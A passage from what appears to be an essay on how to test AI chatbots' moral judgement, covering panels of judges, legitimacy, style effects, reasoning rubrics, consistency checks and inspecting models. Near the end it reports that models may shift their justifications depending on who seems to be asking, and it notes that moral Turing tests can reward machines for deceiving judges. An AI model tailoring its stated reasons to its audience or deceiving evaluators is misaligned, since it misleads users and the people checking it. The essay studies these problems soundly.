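Lotteries also protect small minorities poorly. If 1,000 of the town's residents are Roma, a panel of 100 will have no Roma member about 37 per cent of the time. Reserving seats would prevent this, but it brings back the problem of choosing the groups.

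### Do people outside the room accept the result?

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia drew 160 people by lot for an assembly to consider whether to change its voting system. After nearly a year of study, they overwhelmingly recommended a new one. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, but the government had required 60 per cent. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent. Surveys around the first referendum suggested that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal, partly because they saw its members as ordinary people like themselves. But many voters knew little about the assembly.

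Ireland's assemblies are better known. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted in an assembly of 99 citizens supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. But in March 2024, large majorities rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that followed from another assembly's work. The government had changed the wording, so it is hard to say whether voters were rejecting the assembly's advice.

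These results show how often the public agrees with an assembly, but Mirela asks why she should accept a decision she thinks is wrong. An Irish opponent of abortion who accepted the change in 2018 had just taken part in a referendum, which gave him a much more familiar reason to accept it than anything the assembly had done. Evidence from advisory assemblies can't show whether the losers would accept a panel with the final word.

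A panel's members can spend months on a question that most voters have no time for, and the public can then approve or reject their answer in a referendum. That would be practical for a few broad rules about chatbots, but not for every new model.

### Who chooses the choosers?

A panel chosen by lottery still depends on the people who run the lottery. Early in 2018, the Irish assembly had to remove seven replacement members because a recruiter for the polling company had found them through personal contacts instead of at random. Somebody also has to decide which names go into the draw, which traits to balance and what to ask. In the 2023 experiment, staff at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, whom the public had not chosen, decided to consult Americans rather than people worldwide, picked the survey company, wrote the screening questions and decided which statements to remove.

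If Mirela asks what gave the organiser the right to choose the judges, the organiser may say that the housing ministry appointed her. Mirela can then ask who gave the ministry that right, and so on. These questions either never end, lead back to someone already named, or stop at someone whom nobody properly chose. So if a panel were legitimate only when someone legitimate had chosen it, no panel could be legitimate.

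The same regress applies to parliaments. No electorate voted itself into existence, yet people have reason to accept election results. Since the regress would rule out every institution, it is no special objection to panels. It does suggest that legitimacy must come partly from something other than a proper appointment, and there are several possible sources.

One possible reason is that the panel has the backing of an existing democratic authority. A parliament could pass a law on how to choose panels and what their verdicts may decide. Mirela might dislike the law, but she could campaign to change it, as with any other law. Abiri favours public institutions for this reason, and suggests that citizens could help draft the constitutions that companies use in training. But people in dozens of countries use the same chatbot, and no parliament represents them all. Governments also have their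 own interests. Abiri recounts that the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude in February 2026, and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A government in such a dispute would be an awkward choice to appoint the judges of that company's model. A parliament elected by a prejudiced majority may also give Mirela little protection.

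The two sides can also agree on a procedure, as companies do in commercial arbitration, where each often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. A landlords' association and a Roma organisation could each name four judges, and the eight could draw the ninth by lot from a list that both sides accept. Each side then has a reason to accept the verdict because it agreed to the procedure, so no higher authority has to be legitimate. This also works across borders. But both sides must be organised, and somebody must decide that the Roma organisation speaks for Roma tenants and that students or wheelchair users don't need a side of their own. Either side can also refuse to agree until it gets the panel it wants.

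A right to challenge judges, by contrast, lets people correct a bad choice afterwards. Lawyers can object to a juror who knows the defendant, and Mirela could object to a judge who owns the building in question. This fits the model that Schuster and Kilov recommend, in which people can contest a decision and have it corrected. To use such a right, she would need to know who the judges were and what reasons they gave, and she would need help if she lacked the time or couldn't afford a lawyer. The people who hear her challenge must also be independent of the organiser, who would otherwise be reviewing her own decision.

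Someone has to choose those people too, so the regress remains. But they would answer a narrower question. They can check records to see whether a judge owns the building, and landlords and Roma families can agree on the answer without agreeing about what is fair.

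## Can a test be designed so that less depends on who judges?

Mirela would have little reason to challenge the judges if landlords, tenants and Roma families were all likely to reach the same verdict. The organiser can't make the judges agree about fairness, but some of their disagreement may come from how she runs the test. She can change what the judges see, what she asks them and which answers she accepts. She could also inspect the machine itself instead of using judges.

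### Hiding the source and matching the style

The easiest change is to hide who wrote each answer, so that judges can't mark an answer down because a machine wrote it. This works only if the judges can't guess the author, and people judging GPT-4's answers usually could once they knew that it had written half of them. Judges who suspect nothing may still prefer longer or smoother prose, and some groups may care about this more than others.

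*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, argues that style explains why people rated GPT-4's moral answers above the students'. Aharoni and colleagues had let GPT-4's answers run longer than the students' to keep the material realistic. That choice is reasonable for testing whose answers people prefer, but in a test of who reasons better about morality, the difference in prose could account for much of the result.

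An organiser could measure how much. She would rewrite the machine's answer in the student's style and the student's answer in the machine's, then show each judge one of the four versions. Suppose the average scores out of 7 are:

| | Machine's style | Student's style |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's content | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Student's content | 5.2 | 4.6 |

In the original versions, the machine leads by 0.8 points, 5.4 to 4.6. Changing the style of either answer moves its score by 0.6 points, while changing the content moves it by 0.2, so style accounts for three-quarters of the machine's lead.

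Garcia and colleagues did part of this when they had a model shorten the AI's answers and add spelling mistakes. In the personal dilemmas, such as whether to push somebody off a bridge, judges then identified the author less than 60 per cent of the time and no longer agreed with the AI more than with the humans. This is weaker support for the style explanation than it seems, because the AI whose answers were edited had no statistically significant lead in those dilemmas before the changes. The researchers left the human answers unchanged, so the experiment fills in only part of the table.

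Rewriting an answer can also change its meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (2025) tested 12 models and found that they altered the moral expressions in texts, by amounts that depended on the task and the instructions. If a student writes "he was wrong to lie, but I'd have done the same" and the rewrite leaves out the second half, the judges will assess a different moral opinion. Somebody has to check each rewrite for such losses, and that person needs a view about which parts of an answer matter morally.

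Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because people use an author's choice of words to work out what the author means. They suggest that future studies might use illustrations instead of prose. But wording is sometimes part of the conduct being judged, and an organiser who removes differences in tone has then decided that tone doesn't count. For example, a chatbot that bluntly tells a man he has six months to live gives him the same information as one that tells him gently, but many people would say it treats him worse.

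Matching the style of two answers also doesn't remove the impression that each has a mind behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare fluent text to the shapes in clouds that people see as faces. They call the effect "linguistic pareidolia" and suggest that knowing the author is a computer may not be enough to prevent it. The impression matters more if the organiser asks whether the machine understands morality than if she asks whether its advice is good.

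The larger limitation is that hiding the source and matching the style can remove only the disagreements caused by source or style. For example, the advice to require two references would exclude Mirela's relatives no matter how the chatbot phrased it.

### Judging the reasoning

People who disagree about the references might still agree on which of two answers thinks the matter through better. The expert-written rubrics of *MoReBench* rely on this. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, put the question to ordinary people, who read pairs of answers to a dilemma and said which one did better at each of five things:

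- identifying the morally relevant features of the situation;
- weighing how important each feature is;
- giving reasons why the features matter;
- combining these reasons into a clear overall judgement;
- noticing what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 short dilemmas from published research and 590 judges. Six language models answered each dilemma, and so did some of a group of 22 online workers. The researchers chose the best of the workers' answers. For the second experiment, with 586 judges, the researchers wanted scenarios that no model could have seen in training. They took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words and mix the relevant features with irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then picked the best 12. Professional philosophers also wrote answers for this experiment.

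The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the online workers.

| Skill | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching an overall judgement | 1 better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

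The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues report them as log-odds, converted here into the chance that judges prefer a model's answer to the human one. For identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had the highest score in the first experiment, at 58 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 53 per cent in that experiment to 41 per cent in the second. All six models are now out of date, so the lasting result is that the same models can look better or worse than people depending on how much of the work the scenario's writer has already done.

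Kilov and colleagues explain that an ordinary test dilemma leaves out irrelevant details and uses words such as "steal" and "lie", which make it obvious what matters. That is probably the main reason for the reversal, but other things also changed. In the first experiment, 69 per cent of the judges lived in the United States or Canada, and in the second, 73 per cent lived in Britain. The human answers also came from a new group of 22 workers. If these workers wrote better answers, every model would have looked worse, although this wouldn't explain why Claude fell further than the others.

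Asking about reasoning did not produce close agreement among the judges either. In the second experiment, on average, 73 per cent of the judges who compared a given pair chose the same answer. Coin tosses would produce agreement of about 64 per cent, because with eight or nine judges per pair, one answer will usually get more than half the votes by chance. Kilov and colleagues did not ask the judges which verdicts they agreed with, so nobody can tell whether people agree more about reasoning than about conclusions.

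The choice of judges still matters, because a judge has to know which features are relevant to say who found them. An answer to the landlord might include the fact that many Roma families have never had a landlord who would write a reference. Mirela would credit the answer with finding the most important fact in the case. A judge who thinks a rule is fair if it applies equally to everybody might call the same fact a distraction.

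The result for the philosophers shows the same difficulty. They did no better than the online workers on any of the five skills, which Kilov and colleagues take as a sign that the two groups reason about equally well. But the judges were also online workers. If the philosophers made subtle points, these lay judges may have missed them or found them irritating. A panel of philosophers might have ranked the answers differently, though it might also have favoured its own profession's habits.

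A test could instead check a model's reasoning against a moral theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the ability to predict how a given population's judgements will divide on a question from the ability to reach a judgement with a justification that follows validly from a given moral theory. Tests often confuse the two, but a model can have either without the other. A test of the second ability needs no sample of the public, and people who reject a theory can still check whether an argument follows from it. But the organiser has to choose the theory, and landlords and Roma families are unlikely to agree on one. Kierans and colleagues add that no general method exists for identifying morally relevant features, so a test covers only the ones its designers thought of.

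### Checking for consistency

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), want tests to stop asking whether a model's verdict is correct, except in extreme cases. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, such as the majority view of a group of workers. On most complicated moral questions, they argue, reasonable people disagree, so no such standard exists. They propose to look for what we look for in each other, which is reasonableness. A reasonable agent:

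- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
- can support them with adequate reasons;
- treats morally similar cases alike;
- makes understandable mistakes when it makes them.

They defend this standard on practical grounds. People with different moralities have to live together, and it is easier to cooperate with someone whose conduct you can predict and who sticks to the reasons they gave you, even if you would have decided differently.

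Of these four requirements, consistency depends least on the judges. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when the researchers reversed the question in a logically identical form. If reporting her and keeping quiet are the only options, a chatbot that says no to both "Should I report her?" and "Should I keep quiet?" has contradicted itself. Mirela and the landlords can all see the contradiction, whatever they think about the case.

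Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors would use many more tests of this kind. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in February 2026, they ask how one could show that a model has moral competence and not just good moral performance. One obstacle is that models have been trained on the standard moral problems and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be imitation. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that testers therefore need new questions that expose a model which is only predicting what people want to hear. They should also repeat each question in different words and formats. In one case cited in the roadmap, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

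Another obstacle is that a single decision can involve many considerations, which matter in some contexts and not in others. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but few people object if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors suggest writing questions with parts that can be changed, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should change its answer when the party is removed, but not when the day changes.

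These checks come closer to measuring moral competence than a panel's approval does, because they test what a model's answer depends on. They need no panel when everyone agrees on what is relevant, as with the day of the week, but in harder cases somebody has to decide. Visitors to the Moral Machine wanted a driverless car to consider a pedestrian's age, and Germany's ethics commission ruled that out. If a model changes its answer when the pedestrian is 70 instead of 20, it is responding to a relevant fact by the visitors' standard and an irrelevant one by the commission's.

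"Morally similar" has the same weakness. Suppose the chatbot gives identical advice about a Roma family and a student, neither of whom has references. A landlord may praise its consistency. Mirela will say that the cases differ, because the student can get a reference next year. A chatbot that reported every escaped slave to his owner would also be consistent, but it would be terrible. Consistency tests can therefore rule out some machines with little help from judges, but they can't show that any machine deserves to pass.

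### Accepting a range of answers

The roadmap's remaining problem is pluralism. Morality varies between cultures and areas of life, so no single set of correct answers will suit a model used worldwide. Haas and colleagues think this may call for a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures. Within each culture, a test could accept a range of answers and fail a machine only for answering outside it.

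A lower pass mark can make a result less sensitive to who is on the panel. Seventy per cent of younger judges and 40 per cent of older ones approved of the advice to move a father into a care home, so with a pass mark of 50 per cent, the result depended on the panel's mix of ages. If the mark is 25 per cent, the advice passes with any mix, because approval in both groups is well above that.

But suppose the chatbot also suggests moving him without telling him first, and 35 per cent of younger and 10 per cent of older judges approve. Now that answer depends on the mix. It is acceptable if younger judges make up at least 60 per cent of the panel:

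0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.25

With the wider range, the problem arises for advice that most people dislike rather than advice that splits them evenly. That is still an improvement if the test consists of dilemmas that divide people evenly, as many moral tests do, because fewer of the answers will be close to the cutoff.

The organiser could let each group set its own range of acceptable answers, but she would still have to combine the ranges. If an answer passes when any one group accepts it, adding a group can only widen the combined range, and a single group of slaveholders would be enough to pass the chatbot that betrays escaped slaves. If every group must accept the answer, each added group can only narrow the range, possibly until no answer passes. Either way, whoever chooses the groups has a large influence on the result. Separate tests for separate cultures raise the same question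 of whom to include within each country. For example, the organiser of a test of Romanian or Slovak morality would have to decide whether the Roma people who live there help set the range.

Philosophers might set the limits by asking which views are reasonable, as Schuster and Kilov do. Their demand for tolerance and individual rights is itself a moral position, and many people reject it, though most readers will probably agree with it. Snoswell and colleagues would exclude only clearly unreasonable verdicts, which sounds less demanding. They found that almost all the theoretical frameworks in the tests they surveyed came from Western philosophy and psychology, so experts who rely on those tests for a sense of what is reasonable may set the limits too narrowly.

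Snoswell and colleagues also want models to be steerable, so that a user or a community can adjust a model's moral outlook within common-sense bounds. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested for this. Steerability would suit a Catholic who wants advice that takes her faith seriously, a choice that hardly requires a panel's approval. It suits Mirela much less, because the landlord is the user. He could steer the chatbot towards his own idea of fairness, and she would have to rely on whoever had set the bounds.

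### Inspecting the machine

Judges can read only the reasons a machine writes down. None of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether those reasons had produced the machine's verdict, and a panel can't find this out by reading more carefully. Arnold and Scheutz would stop testing machines by how well they imitate people. They argue that a moral Turing test can reward a machine for deceiving its judges or for reasoning badly but convincingly. Comparing machines with people may also mean accepting human standards when a machine is capable of better. They propose verification instead, which lets engineers inspect a system's norms and how it applies them before anyone relies on it.

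Checking a system against a precise rule works well when the system is simple. Suppose a program for landlords can recommend any of 200 conditions for applicants, such as a minimum income or two references. Its designers forbid it to recommend any condition that one ethnic group is less than half as likely to meet as another. An engineer can check all 200 conditions against figures for each group and confirm that the program never breaks the rule. A landlord and a Roma tenant who repeated the check would get the same result, and neither would need to trust the other's moral judgement.

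They could still disagree about the rule. Mirela may think that "less than half as likely" permits far too much, and the landlord may think that the program should ignore ethnic differences. But they can read the rule and argue about it before the program has turned anyone away, and they know that the program will follow whatever they decide.

Language models fit this scheme badly because they contain no list of rules, only billions of numbers adjusted in training. A developer can write down what it wants in a constitution and train a model on it, but the constitution doesn't prove what the model learned.

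Researchers can look inside a model to some extent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work showing that moral concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty can be read from a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. Researchers typically record the activity while the model processes texts that people have labelled, for example as about fairness, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from that activity. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the model's activity contains information about fairness.

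That falls well short of finding a norm. A model can represent that a question concerns fairness without having a settled rule about what is fair, and without using that information when it answers. The same review describes evidence that models' moral behaviour is unstable. They may endorse a principle in the abstract and contradict it in a concrete case, or change their justifications depending on who seems to be asking. An inspector who found the right principle while the model was talking to Mirela might find a different one while it was talking to the landlord.

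This method also depends on judges, because the classifier learned what fairness is from the people who labelled its examples. If they all thought a rule is fair whenever it applies equally to everybody, the classifier may detect no unfairness in the advice about references.

Engineers can sometimes verify a simpler program that they put around the model. For example, they could build a filter that blocks every reply to a landlord that mentions ethnic origin, and confirm that it never misses one. But the filter would let through the advice to require two references, because that advice doesn't mention ethnic origin. The cases that are easiest to write as rules are also the ones where people least needed a panel's help. For subtler cases, verification of language models is still mostly an aspiration, so evaluators have to rely on behavioural tests with human judges.

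### Reporting each group's verdict

The judges still matter after all these changes, but an organiser can at least report each group's verdicts separately. For the landlord's chatbot, that would show approval from all three landlords, two of the three tenants and none of the Roma judges, instead of five votes out of nine. Anyone who thinks the panel had too many landlords could then see how a different mix might have changed the result. Kilov and colleagues recorded their judges' sex, age, religion and country, but they report one set of scores for everyone. Separate figures for Britain and North America would have helped to show whether their models did worse because the scenarios had changed or because the judges had.

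Kierans and colleagues recommend that tests report how well a model matches people's values separately from how well it applies moral principles. A table with both results might show that a chatbot reasons validly from principles that most landlords accept and most Roma tenants reject, which would give its makers much more information than a score of 56 per cent.

Reporting results by group requires more judges. To know a group's approval rate to within about ten percentage points, an organiser needs roughly 100 judges from that group, so ten groups require about 1,000 people. More groups also produce more false alarms. If ten groups all have the same opinion of a machine, and the organiser tests each one for a difference with the usual 5 per cent risk of error, the chance that at least one will appear to differ is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The organiser still has to choose the groups.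 People within each group will also disagree, and a reader who sees "Roma judges: 30 per cent" may forget the three in ten who approved.

A table is useful to a researcher, and to a company that wants to know whom its chatbot is failing, but it is least useful to people who need one answer. A landlord deciding whether to trust the chatbot will see that landlords approve of it, while Mirela will see that people like her don't. The organiser declined to choose between the judges, so each reader can choose the ones they prefer, but only the landlord's choice will affect who gets the flat.

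A housing ministry that has to license the chatbot or refuse needs a rule for turning the table into a decision, and the groups will disagree about the rule. The table may still help the ministry find a better option than a plain yes or no. If all the groups approve of the chatbot's advice on repairs and deposits, and disagree only about its advice on choosing tenants, the ministry can license it for repairs and deposits but not for choosing tenants.
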